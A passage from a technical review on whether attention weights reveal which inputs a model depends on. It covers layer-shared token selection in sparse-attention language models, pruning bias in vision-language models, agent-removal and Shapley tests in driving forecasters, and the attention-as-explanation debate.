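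Bai and colleagues then removed some of the indexers. In one version, they kept evenly spaced indexers. In another, a search removed indexers one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least harmed the model's text prediction. They also trained a version with evenly spaced indexers so that each indexer learned to serve several layers. The table shows average scores on five long-text benchmarks.

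| Indexers kept | Evenly spaced | Chosen by search | Evenly spaced, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 50.2 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| half | 47.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| a quarter | 43.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| an eighth | 35.3 | 46.1 | not tested |

If the layers are chosen well, three quarters of them can reuse an earlier layer's selection of tokens with almost no drop in score. A poor choice at the same ratio lowers the score by 7.2 points without further training. The layers that most need their own selection tend to be early ones and those at transitions between groups of similar layers. Results were similar on GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters. With a quarter of the indexers, which select the tokens, its score fell from 78.4 to 72.7 when the remaining indexers were evenly spaced, but only to 78.0 when a search was used to choose which ones to keep.

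Deployed models now reuse selections in this way. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), GLM-5.2 has one indexer for every four sparse-attention layers. The number of layers that can safely share a selection varies, though. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no measurable loss when pairs of layers shared a selection, but lower accuracy on long texts when groups of four did, even with indexers trained for sharing.

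*LatentIndex* (2026) keeps some of the savings while selecting tokens separately for each layer. The layers share the stored information used for selection, but each scores the tokens itself. This recovers up to 3.28 percentage points more attention than reusing selections as IndexCache does, which suggests that the most-attended tokens still differ somewhat between layers.

Overlap is also harder to interpret when a model is trained or designed to share selections across layers. After training with shared selections, layers may select the same tokens because they have adapted to the same list. In *You Only Index Once* (2026), the decoder layers share one selection by design, so their overlap is always complete and can't show whether they would have selected the same tokens independently.

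### Why overlap is a poor guide to what a layer needs

Overlap and recovered attention can differ widely in the same model. In a version of LongCat-Flash-Lite with full attention, Zan and colleagues found that neighbouring layers share 57.4% of their top tokens, yet one layer's selection captures 93.2% of its neighbour's attention. These figures come from texts of about 8,000 tokens. If the researchers selected 2,048 tokens, as the model usually does, chance would produce an overlap of 25% to 33%.

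The 93.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because in the same model the first few tokens and the most recent thousand or so receive about 83% of the attention on average. A selection that includes these tokens would capture most of the attention without identifying anything relevant in the rest of the text, and would need only about 10 of the remaining 17 percentage points to reach 93.2%.

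The same caution applies to Deshmukh and colleagues, who report recovered attention above 98% for most nearby layers in Llama-3.1-8B. *Pay Attention to What You Need* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that the highest-scoring tokens in language models are often the first token or near neighbours of the current one, and frequently receive over 70% of the attention.

Bai and colleagues used similarity between layers to choose which indexers to remove. For each pair of layers, they measured how little a layer's attention output changed when it used the tokens selected by the other layer. They then kept the set of indexers that maximised total similarity. With half the indexers kept, this method scored 49.8 on three benchmarks, compared with 50.7 for evenly spaced indexers and 54.0 for the original model, so the similarity measure did not help.

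The layer groups with high token overlap also didn't fully match the groups that the successful search found. Bai and colleagues point out that overlap measures how many tokens differ but not which ones. A few missing tokens can slightly change a layer's output, and the effect can grow through the remaining layers. At the junction, two layers could share nine of their top ten agents while only one includes the crossing car.

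### Pruning can work even when the selection is poor

Good performance after pruning doesn't prove that the method kept the right tokens, as research on models that answer questions about images shows. *Feather the Throttle* (Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2024) studied a method that discards image tokens after layer 3 of the language model, keeping those that receive the most attention from the last word of the question. Removing 75% of the image tokens lowered scores on seven benchmarks by only 0.1% to 7.9%. On its own, this result would look like strong evidence that the model identifies the important tokens early.

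However, the remaining tokens came mostly from the bottom of the image, with an average position 80.7% of the way down. The model reads image tokens row by row from the top, and its position encoding favours tokens close to the question, so the bottom rows have an advantage regardless of their content. Performance fell by 86% to 91% on tasks that required locating an object, and by 42% on reading text in images.

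Information from the discarded tokens might have reached the remaining ones in the first three layers, before the discarded tokens were removed. Endo and colleagues checked this by deleting the same tokens before they entered the language model. Performance hardly changed, so the benchmarks on which pruning had little effect didn't require much detail from the image. Removing the position encoding from the ranking reduced the bias and greatly improved the results.

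*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same bias across 8,910 test questions and finds that some attention-based methods do worse than choosing tokens at random. But Endo and colleagues found that pruning after layer 16 reduced accuracy only slightly, and that the selected tokens then covered the relevant part of the image more closely. In *LearnPruner*, Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026) found that text-to-image attention in the middle layers resists positional bias and works well for pruning. *When Text Matters* (2026) gets good results by selecting tokens before the language model starts and again at its midpoint, using the question as a guide.

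Pruning can succeed in late layers because no image token matters any more. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, estimated a token's information by keeping it as the only image token from a given layer onwards, then measuring how much the probability of the correct answer changed when they removed it too. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention-based selection kept more information than random selection in the first layers, but less by layer 14.

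When Wu and colleagues removed every image token at layer 16, the model performed almost normally on a general benchmark. For questions about text in images, they could remove the tokens with little effect only from about layer 24. When the tokens are left in, the late layers still compute attention weights for them, and the same tokens could rank highest in all of those layers without affecting the answer. Similarly, the crossing car's token could still rank highest in a planner's last layers when removing it there would no longer affect the plan.

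### Models in which the favoured tokens change

*FOCUS* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that generate text by filling in a block of, for example, 32 blank tokens over several steps. At each step, the models are confident enough to fill in only about 10% of the block. In layer 0, the blanks that the model was about to fill in received no more attention from the rest of the block than the other blanks did. From layer 1, they received clearly more.

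This difference was visible only after Liang and colleagues excluded the tokens that the model had already filled in, which dominated the attention. They suggest that layer 0 can't distinguish the blanks because its queries and keys come from tokens that haven't yet exchanged any information.

FOCUS uses the increase in attention from layer 0 to layer 1 to decide which blanks to process further. With a budget of two blanks per step, it scored 90.3 on school mathematics problems when it chose the highest-ranked blanks, 40.4 when it chose at random, and 33.4 when it chose the lowest-ranked. The ranking therefore contains useful information, which the score for the highest-ranked blanks alone could not have shown. But the ranking predicts which blanks the model is ready to fill in, not which parts of the input are relevant to the answer. Later layers can also still attend to the other blanks,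 and the model can return to them at the next step.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *LayerCake* that the type of token that receives the most attention changes with depth. They sorted the tokens of factual questions into punctuation, content words and function words such as "the", and measured attention from the first word of the answer in a 32-layer Llama 2 model. Punctuation received the most attention in layers 0–4. Attention shifted towards content words in layers 5–16, away from them in layers 17–27, and back towards them in the last four layers. Comparing only a middle layer with the last would miss the drop in layers 17–27.

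The punctuation group includes the start-of-text marker, a typical attention sink that receives strong attention in nearly every layer. The top-ranked token can therefore stay the same while the ranking below it changes considerably.

Wu and colleagues also blocked attention to each type of token in different ranges of layers and measured how much accuracy fell on a sentence-completion test. Blocking had the largest effect in the early layers, and blocking punctuation did more harm than blocking content words. Blocking a sink redistributes a large amount of attention to other tokens, so the greater harm from blocking punctuation doesn't mean that punctuation carries the facts.

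### What pruning would show in a driving model

Successful pruning shows that later layers don't need the discarded tokens on the tasks tested. It doesn't show that an early layer computed which tokens were relevant, because pruning based on a fixed preference for part of the input can also succeed. In a driving model, keeping the five nearest agents might work well in most scenes because the nearest agents usually matter most, or because the ego vehicle could have planned without any of them.

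Results from language models may not apply to agents. Layers that share a set of 2,048 tokens from a long text can still weight those tokens very differently, so sharing the set is much weaker agreement than sharing a top five. The first layers aren't comparable either. In a language model, the first layer receives tokens that haven't been mixed yet, and both Deshmukh and colleagues and Yang and colleagues leave that layer unrestricted. In MTR, the first decoder layer follows six encoder layers, so even if it ranked agents well, much of that might be due to the encoder.

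A fair test in a driving model would use the first decoder layer to select five agents, prevent later layers from attending to the others, and compare the resulting plans with those based on the five nearest agents and on five random ones. It should focus on scenes where a more distant agent matters, such as when a fast car approaches the junction from behind a row of parked cars. The analyst should also repeat the test with the unselected agents deleted from the input, because the encoder may already have passed information about them to the selected agents' tokens.

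## Testing whether the output depends on other agents

An analyst should check that the crossing car affects the plan at all before looking for the layer where it does. To check, the analyst compares the model's outputs before and after changing the input. This comparison doesn't use attention weights, so attention sinks and mixed tokens can't distort the result, but a poorly made change to the input can.

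### Removing, replacing or moving an agent

The simplest change is to remove the agent. Recordings of road users' tracks usually flag each measurement as valid or invalid. *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) removes an agent by marking all its measurements as invalid, after checking that each model ignores such entries. Other models treat the scene as a graph, with a connection from each neighbour to the agent whose path they predict. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) removes a neighbour from these models by cutting its connection. If the model works from camera images, the analyst has to erase the car and fill in the road behind it.

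Replacement puts another agent, such as a car from a different scene, in the removed one's place. The number of agents stays the same, so the plan can't change merely because the scene is emptier. But the new car may drive through a wall or straight at the ego, so the analyst should average over many replacements.

A third option is to keep the agent and change its path. If the crossing car at the junction stops at the line instead of driving on, a plan that depends on the car should change from braking to continuing.

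In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) looked for failures by searching for small shifts in one pedestrian's observed path that would make a model predict a collision. In six models, shifts averaging 3 to 11 cm raised the share of scenes with a predicted collision from 7–16% to 59–90%. In one of these models, random shifts of about 20 cm raised the share only from 7% to 18%.

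Despite these failures, at least one of the models does condition on other agents, though not reliably enough to prevent collisions. Saadatnejad and colleagues repeated the search on the assumption that the neighbours' predicted paths would not change. In the example they show, the attack failed because the model moved the neighbours out of the way.

Many models also generate trajectories partly at random, so the analyst should first run the unchanged scene several times. An effect no larger than the differences between those runs is not evidence that the output depends on other agents.

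### Shapley values and redundant agents

Removing agents one at a time can miss an effect that two of them share. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians who both block the car's path. If one disappears, the car still has to wait for the other. Suppose a model's prediction error depends on pedestrians A and B as follows.

| Neighbours in the input | Error |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
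| A only | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.6 |

Removing either pedestrian from the full scene leaves the error at 0.6, so neither seems to matter. Yet removing both raises it to 1.0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by averaging an agent's effect over all subsets of the other agents. The Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all subsets S of the neighbours that exclude i

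Here n is the number of neighbours, |S| is the number in the subset S, and v(S) is the error when the model receives only the neighbours in S. If the neighbours are added one by one in a random order, the fraction in square brackets is the probability that exactly those in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change in error when i is added.

With two pedestrians, A comes first in half of the orderings and changes the error by 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. In the other half, A comes second and doesn't change the error. A's Shapley value is therefore ½ × (−0.4) + ½ × 0 = −0.2, and B's is the same. A negative value means the agent reduces the error. The two values add up to −0.4, the difference in error between having both neighbours and having none.

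Shapley values don't show that A and B are redundant, because their values would also be −0.2 if each independently lowered the error by 0.2. Reporting the effects of single removals alongside the Shapley values distinguishes the two cases, because removing only A raises the error by 0.2 if the effects are independent but leaves it unchanged if A and B are redundant.

Calculating the values exactly also takes a lot of computing time. With 24 neighbours, each scene has almost 17 million subsets, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of random orders.

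### Pedestrians who seem to walk alone

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) gave an early reason to doubt that forecasting models benefit from information about other agents. It tested a very simple method, which assumes that each pedestrian will keep their latest speed and direction. On two standard datasets, ETH and UCY, this method had an average error of 0.39 metres over the next 4.8 seconds, compared with 0.45 metres for SR-LSTM, a neural network designed to take neighbours into account.

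Schöller and colleagues then trained two other networks with different information about each pedestrian's 12 nearest neighbours. One was a basic feed-forward network and the other, RED, was among the best at the time. The table gives their average errors in metres.

| Network | No neighbours | Neighbours' past positions | Neighbours' true future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
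| RED | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Prediction error did not fall even when the input included the neighbours' true future positions, which no real system could have. Schöller and colleagues suggest that interactions between pedestrians are either unpredictable or too weak on average to matter. Another possible explanation is that the network failed to learn how to use the positions. In one scene, the feed-forward network had the future positions of a standing group and still predicted a path through it.

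The comparison is between separately trained networks, so it shows whether this kind of network gains from information about neighbours, but not whether a particular trained network responds to them.

Makansi and colleagues tested this by removing neighbours from the input of already-trained models. The table gives the errors for one of these models, Trajectron++. The datasets use different scales, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

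| Dataset | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY (pedestrians) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Stanford Drone Dataset (campus traffic) | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| nuScenes (city driving) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SportVU (professional basketball) | 4.86 | 6.62 |

In basketball, where players constantly react to one another, removing the neighbours raised the error by 36%. The error rose by 57% in a version that processes each neighbour separately. This type of model can therefore learn to use other agents when doing so improves its predictions.

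Makansi and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which were positive for agents that improved the prediction. They took the value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged it over the dataset. On the three pedestrian and traffic datasets, this score was close to zero and almost the same as for a random agent inserted into the scene. The result is fairly strong, because picking the best of several noisy values should favour the real neighbours. They reached the same conclusions when they replaced basketball players with players from other games instead of removing them.

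They conclude that on the common datasets, the models use only the past path of the agent they are predicting. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because all their scores measure accuracy, which can stay the same when the prediction changes. For example, if removing a neighbour moved the prediction from one metre left of the true path to one metre right of it, the error would be the same.

### The CausalAgents benchmark

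Roelofs and colleagues built a removal test for driving that uses human judgement to decide which agents should matter. Five people watched each 20-second recording from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driving in place of the automated car. An agent counts as causal if at least one of the five marked it. On average, 13% of the agents in a scene are causal. In the main test, they remove all the non-causal agents, which should leave the correct trajectory unchanged.

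The error measure, minADE, is the average distance between the recorded trajectory and the closest of the model's six predictions. Removing all non-causal agents raised the minADE of the forecasting model MultiPath++ only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because improvements in some scenes largely cancelled out deteriorations in others. The error in a single scene went up or down by 0.141 metres on average, or 37.5% of the original error. Across six versions of three models, including Wayformer and Scene Transformer, this average change was 25% to 38% of the original error.

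The next table gives the average change in either direction over all six versions.

| Agents removed | Change in minADE (m) |
|---|---|
| all causal agents | 0.145 |
| all non-causal agents | 0.131 |
| as many non-causal agents as there are causal ones | 0.051 |
| all stationary agents | 0.089 |

Removing all the non-causal agents has nearly as large an effect as removing all the causal ones, mainly because there are many more of them. When equal numbers are removed, the causal agents have almost three times the effect. The models therefore respond more to the agents that people consider relevant. But causal agents are on average 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all agents, so a stronger response to nearby agents could explain at least part of the difference.

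Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons why non-causal agents affect the models' predictions. The models may have learned accidental patterns, such as a link between parked cars and a certain manoeuvre, and one model became more sensitive to these agents when it trained for too long. Nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data. The models may also use other cars to work out where the road is, since some predictions broke the road rules after the cars were removed.

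*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) argues that some of these changes may be correct. The labellers were not expected to trace indirect influence, such as a car far ahead that brakes and forces the next car to brake. They also judged agents one by one, while the test removes them in groups. In a simulation of pedestrians, the ego often changed its path when more than two individually non-causal neighbours disappeared together.

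In simulation, researchers can also measure an agent's true effect by rerunning the scene without it and letting the other agents react. Rahimi and colleagues compared these effects with the changes that six forecasting models predicted. The average discrepancy was 0.02 to 0.05 for non-causal neighbours, 0.33 to 0.72 for neighbours that affected the ego directly, and 0.35 to 0.72 for those that affected it only through another agent. In every model, the average discrepancy was largest for the indirect group.

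Rahimi and colleagues take the small discrepancy for non-causal neighbours as a sign that the models are already fairly robust. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model whose output didn't depend on other agents at all would score almost perfectly on those neighbours. The result for AutoBots, one of the more accurate models, is more informative. Its output changed in response to causal neighbours, but usually too little.

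### Helpful and harmful neighbours

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to identify which individual neighbours improve a forecast. v(S) is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what happened. The paper calls neighbours that improve the forecast Super Agents and those that worsen it Confounding Agents. Confounding Agents need not be confounders in the statistical sense, where a confounder is a common cause of two things.

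Jost and colleagues tested five models. QEANet and LAformer predict single agents on nuScenes. MTR and EDA do the same on the Waymo dataset, and they trained both on a fifth of the data. BeTop, trained on the full Waymo dataset, predicts two interacting agents together. Each model had five training runs with different random seeds, except BeTop, which had three. The table gives the average minADE in metres when the model receives all neighbours, only the helpful ones, or none. For MTR and EDA, it covers only scenes with at most 24 agents.

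| Model | All neighbours | Only helpful | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

All five models predict better with neighbours than without them. MTR's design alone does not show whether its output depends on neighbours, but removing all of them raises its error by 28%.

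Jost and colleagues say that the helpful and harmful effects of neighbours nearly cancel out, but how much they cancel varies greatly between models. In QEANet, the helpful neighbours alone would reduce the error by 0.155 metres, but all neighbours together reduce it by only 0.063 metres, so the remaining neighbours undo about 60% of the benefit. They undo about a quarter of the benefit in BeTop and about 3% in MTR, where the difference of 0.005 metres is well below the variation between training runs.

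A real system also could not reach the accuracy in the "only helpful" column by filtering its input, because Jost and colleagues use the recorded future to identify the helpful neighbours. Keeping only those neighbours would lower the error even if every neighbour shifted the prediction at random, since some would happen to shift it towards what the driver did.

When one trained QEANet model made its predictions five times, mostly the same neighbours helped each time. But across five separately trained models, agreement on which neighbours helped was close to chance. So although the average benefit of neighbours is fairly stable, the neighbours that provide it vary between trained models. If one model benefits from the crossing car, another trained with the same design and data may not.

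Jost and colleagues also compared the neighbours that helped MTR with the human labels from CausalAgents. Agents labelled causal helped consistently across the five training runs only slightly more often than expected by chance, and agents labelled non-causal did so about as often as expected by chance.

As a remedy, they added an information bottleneck, a module that compresses what the model has encoded about its neighbours. The training penalises the amount of information that gets through, so the module should keep only what helps to predict the target agent. The results were mixed:

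- On the full validation set, the error fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres for MTR and from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA.
- QEANet improved from 1.053 to 1.042 metres, but by a similar amount without any neighbours, so it was probably not using them better.
- The error rose from 0.948 to 0.985 metres for LAformer and from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop.
- In MTR, the training runs still disagreed about which neighbours help, and no more of the causal agents helped than before.

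The bottleneck also made MTR and EDA less sensitive to removing agents. In MTR, the average change in error after removing non-causal agents fell from 12.7% to 11.6%, which is an improvement. The change after removing causal agents also fell, from 61.7% to 58.1%, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that ignored all other agents would have a change of zero.

### Three questions about one removal

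Removing the crossing car can answer three different questions, depending on what the analyst compares.

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Does the output change? | the plans with and without the car |
| Does the car make the output more accurate? | each plan with the recorded trajectory |
| Does the car matter in the scene? | what a driver would do with and without it, according to human judgement or a simulation |

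Only the first question is about conditioning on other agents. To answer it, Roelofs and colleagues draw the six predicted trajectories on a grid of half-metre squares, once for each version of the scene. They divide the number of squares that both sets of trajectories cross by the number that either set crosses. The measure needs no recorded trajectory, but it doesn't account for speed. If the ego brakes in its lane instead of driving on, the result changes only because the braking path is shorter. Comparing positions at each moment would be better for the junction.

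Prediction error is harder to interpret when the removed agent influenced the recorded driver. Suppose the driver braked for a crossing car. If a good model drives on when that car is removed from the input, its error rises because the recorded braking is no longer appropriate. The larger error shows that the car provided useful information, but it doesn't show that the new plan is bad.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used image editing to remove single objects from 210 street scenes and gave the edited scenes to Alpamayo 1, a driving model that works from camera images. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the recorded one. Among the objects whose removal changed the output most, the size of the change was almost uncorrelated with whether accuracy rose or fell (a rank correlation of 0.03).

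An object can also influence the output without being relevant to driving. Removing a red traffic light moved the average trajectory by 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, which seems sensible, but in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Large objects tended to have more influence. Panda and colleagues attribute this to their physical size, but removing a large object also alters more of the image. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road would show how much of the effect comes from the editing.

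These rankings also varied with the random seed, even though the model had not changed. Across three runs with different seeds, only about 40% of the top three objects stayed in the top three, so the crossing car's rank in a single run would be weak evidence.

Whether an agent affects a forecast and whether it improves the forecast are separate questions, because an agent can have a strong effect and still make the forecast worse. Removing causal agents, the ones people consider relevant, changes MTR's error about five times as much as removing non-causal ones, so MTR clearly responds to them. Yet causal agents are only slightly more likely than chance to improve its forecasts consistently.

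### When removal misleads

Removing an agent can change the output just because the edited scene is unlike the model's normal input. Panda and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1 a single still image and blanked all its other cameras, so even their unedited scenes differed from what it normally receives. With recorded tracks, removing one or two agents is less likely to cause this problem than emptying the scene. Training with some agents removed can also help. Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary agents while training a version of MultiPath++, which lowered its error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres and reduced the average change after removing non-causal agents from 0.226 to 0.183 metres.

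Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took more care when editing camera images. When a driving model named an object in its written explanation, they removed that object from every frame and camera view. Five people rated three editing tools for realism and completeness. The best tool, which also erases shadows and reflections, scored 4.6 out of 5, while the other two scored below 3.7. Manalu and colleagues then discarded scenes with visible traces, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. They report each change in the trajectory relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, which makes it easier to compare models with different overall sensitivity to images.

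Even after a perfect edit, the ego's own motion can still reflect the agent that was removed. Manalu and colleagues keep the ego's recorded speed and path unchanged. If the ego had already started braking for a pedestrian, the model still receives that braking as input and may continue to slow down after the pedestrian is removed. The test then measures only the pedestrian's effect beyond what is already reflected in the ego's recent motion. Choosing a moment before the ego reacts avoids this problem.

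Deleting a token can also move all later tokens up one place, which may itself change the output. In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) trained transformers to control teams of three agents, with learned markers for each agent's identity and place in the list. Reordering the agents alone changed about half of the actions. Masking the crossing car while leaving the other tokens in place avoids this shift. In many models, marking the car's measurements invalid does the same. Unlike value zeroing, masking still redistributes the ego's attention.

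A test can also mislead when the output doesn't change. When Thakur and Singhal penalised sensitivity to order more strongly, reordering changed only 11% of the actions. But all three agents chose the same action 88% of the time, so there was less for reordering to change. Before concluding that a planner ignores the crossing car, an analyst should check that its plans vary between scenes at all.

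The test should include enough scenes in which another agent forces the ego to react, with their results reported separately, because averages can hide rare but important cases. If removing the crossing car raised the error by two metres in 1% of scenes and changed nothing in the rest, the average error would rise by only two centimetres. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ had the same error with and without neighbours, while removing them raised QEANet's error by 6% and LAformer's by 8%. The evaluations differ in several ways, but the later results suggest that a null result for one model doesn't prove that a dataset lacks useful interactions.

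## Checking attention against the effect of removing an agent

The analyst can now rank the agents at the junction by how much attention the ego gives each one and by how much the plan changes when each one is removed. If the rankings agree, attention could replace removal, which requires an extra run of the model for every agent. Researchers disputed a similar comparison for language models in 2019, and most of its difficulties also affect the driving studies.

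### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts, answer questions about them, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their main design, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the network uses that average to make its prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and very different weights should change the prediction.

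To test whether attention ranks words by their effect on the output, they deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the output changed. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews, τ averaged about 0.3, so the rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, against 50% by chance. For posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only 0.05 to 0.14. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, τ was about 0.375 higher on average, so much of the disagreement probably arises because the recurrent network mixes information across words before the attention layer, as transformer layers do across tokens.

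In their other test, Jain and Wallace kept each text the same and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. They found such weights for many texts. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same.

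This can happen even when a word matters. If the vectors for "waste" and "was" both encode the sentence's negative tone, their weighted average is nearly the same whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Deleting "waste" could still change both vectors and the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, call the comparison with word deletion "convincing" but reject the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from altering the attention weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained network would compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded on all four tasks they tried, but keeping the predictions the same generally limited them to smaller changes in the weights than Jain and Wallace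 had found.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news tasks, making all the attention weights equal lowered F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, by less than 0.01. Changing the weights can hardly matter in such tasks, so they dropped both. They also trained the same network from eight random seeds and found that the weights vary by chance, especially for patients without diabetes in a task based on hospital notes.

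Finally, they supplied fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives its F1 score on four tasks.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
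| network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights help the simple network on every task, so they contain information about which words are useful. The alternative weights are much worse on three of the four tasks. But a word can be useful to a second network without having determined the first network's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what produced the output. They accept that their trained alternatives are a warning to anyone who uses attention as a faithful explanation, and the analyst at the junction needs a faithful one.

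How easily a network can reach the same predictions with different attention also depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method failed to produce different weights for question answering or sentence inference. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternative weights usually caused a larger loss of accuracy in imitating the original predictions when the original network was also trained to predict words.

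Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the attention weights of single items and groups to zero, rescaled the rest and recomputed the predicted class. Removing the most-attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one. In one type of network, however, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts.

They then removed items from the top of the ranking until the predicted class changed. The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than a random one, but many more than a ranking by gradients with respect to the attention weights. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed words before attention, the gradient ranking found a smaller group of items whose removal changed the class for more than half of the texts.

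### Evidence for attention in driving models

The most direct support in driving comes from Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022), in *Importance is in your attention*. They trained LaneGCN, a forecasting model with two layers in which agents exchange information, on the driving dataset nuPlan. They measure an agent's importance by the length of the vector it contributes to the ego, which resembles norm-weighted attention more than a raw attention weight.

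In 2,000 scenes, they removed the highest-scoring agent and measured how far the ego's predicted trajectory moved. The correlation between the agent's score and this distance was 0.48. It was 0.34 when they removed the second-ranked agent instead, and 0.21 for the third.

These correlations compare different scenes, so they show that a top-ranked agent with a high score tends to matter more than a top-ranked agent with a low score in another scene, but not that it matters more than the second-ranked agent in its own scene. Hazard and colleagues take the decline from 0.48 to 0.21 as evidence that the model ranks agents correctly. The decline could also occur because scores probably vary less among lower-ranked agents, and a narrower range can lower a correlation even if the scores are equally informative. The reported strength is also uncertain, because a correlation of 0.48 implies that a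 straight-line fit explains 23% of the variation in movement, but the paper gives 12.8%.

Hazard and colleagues also compared three ways of combining the two layers.

| Score used | Correlation with trajectory change |
|---|---|
| higher of the two layers | 0.524 |
| average of the two layers | 0.498 |
| last layer | 0.512 |

They conclude that the choice makes little difference. But they report no result for the first layer alone, and the last layer supplies half of the average, so the comparison can't show whether an early layer identifies the important agents equally well. The two layers did weight agents differently. In the median scene, the largest change in any agent's share of attention between the two layers was 0.37.

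The model gave most of its attention to agents directly ahead of the ego vehicle. A rule that always picks the car ahead might therefore perform as well, but the study did not test one.

In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) compared attention with a simple rule. PlanT is a planner whose tokens represent vehicles and sections of the route, and it learned by imitating a rule-based expert driver in the CARLA simulator. They summed the attention that PlanT's output token gave each vehicle across all layers and heads. They then had the expert drive while detecting only the vehicle with the highest total.

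With this restriction, the expert kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it could detect only the nearest vehicle. PlanT's attention therefore often identifies a vehicle the expert needs to avoid, even one that is not close. In one failure, PlanT gave the most attention to a car just behind the ego vehicle and missed the relevant one.

However, the experiment never changes PlanT's input, so it can't establish that PlanT's plan depends on the chosen vehicle. It also favors attention that concentrates on one vehicle, because the expert brakes for one vehicle at a time. Ranking vehicles by how much removing them affected a second planner scored 82.8%. This planner had a different architecture and no attention, so the lower score doesn't mean that attention is a better measure than removal.

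*VLG-Drive* tests whether the planner depends on what it attends to. The planner's memory contains 1,530 cells, each representing part of a camera image. Replacing the features of the most-attended 5% with an average moved the planned positions by 0.717 metres, compared with 0.066 metres for an equal number of random cells and 0.0009 metres for the least-attended 5%. This planner therefore depends on the most-attended cells as a group.

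Replacing the least-attended cells has a tiny effect, but this mainly shows that the new features did not attract attention either. The replacement takes place where the decoder reads the memory, and a cell with almost no attention weight contributes almost nothing there, whatever its value.

Location alone also predicts the effect fairly well. Cells along the route that the human driver took make up 2.2% of the grid and receive 12.9% of the attention. Replacing them moved the plan by 0.414 metres, compared with 0.043 metres for random cells. That is more movement per cell than for the top 5%, though the effects of different cells may not be additive. Comparing the top 5% with the 5% nearest the route would show what attention adds beyond location.

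The test also seems to cover only 12 scenes, based on how the paper describes selecting them. A highly attended cell might contain the crossing car, part of a parked van or an empty lane, so the result does not establish whether the plan depends on other agents.

### A direct test on PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared attention with the effect of removing individual objects in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They used PlanT 2.0 (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), which extends PlanT by adding pedestrians, traffic lights and other objects to the input. It outputs one series of points that determines the planned speed and another that determines the path.

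PlanT 2.0 has eight layers and no separate decoder. Tokens for objects, the road and the output attend to one another in the same layers. By the last layer, the object tokens may contain information about other objects, and the output tokens may already contain the information needed for the output.

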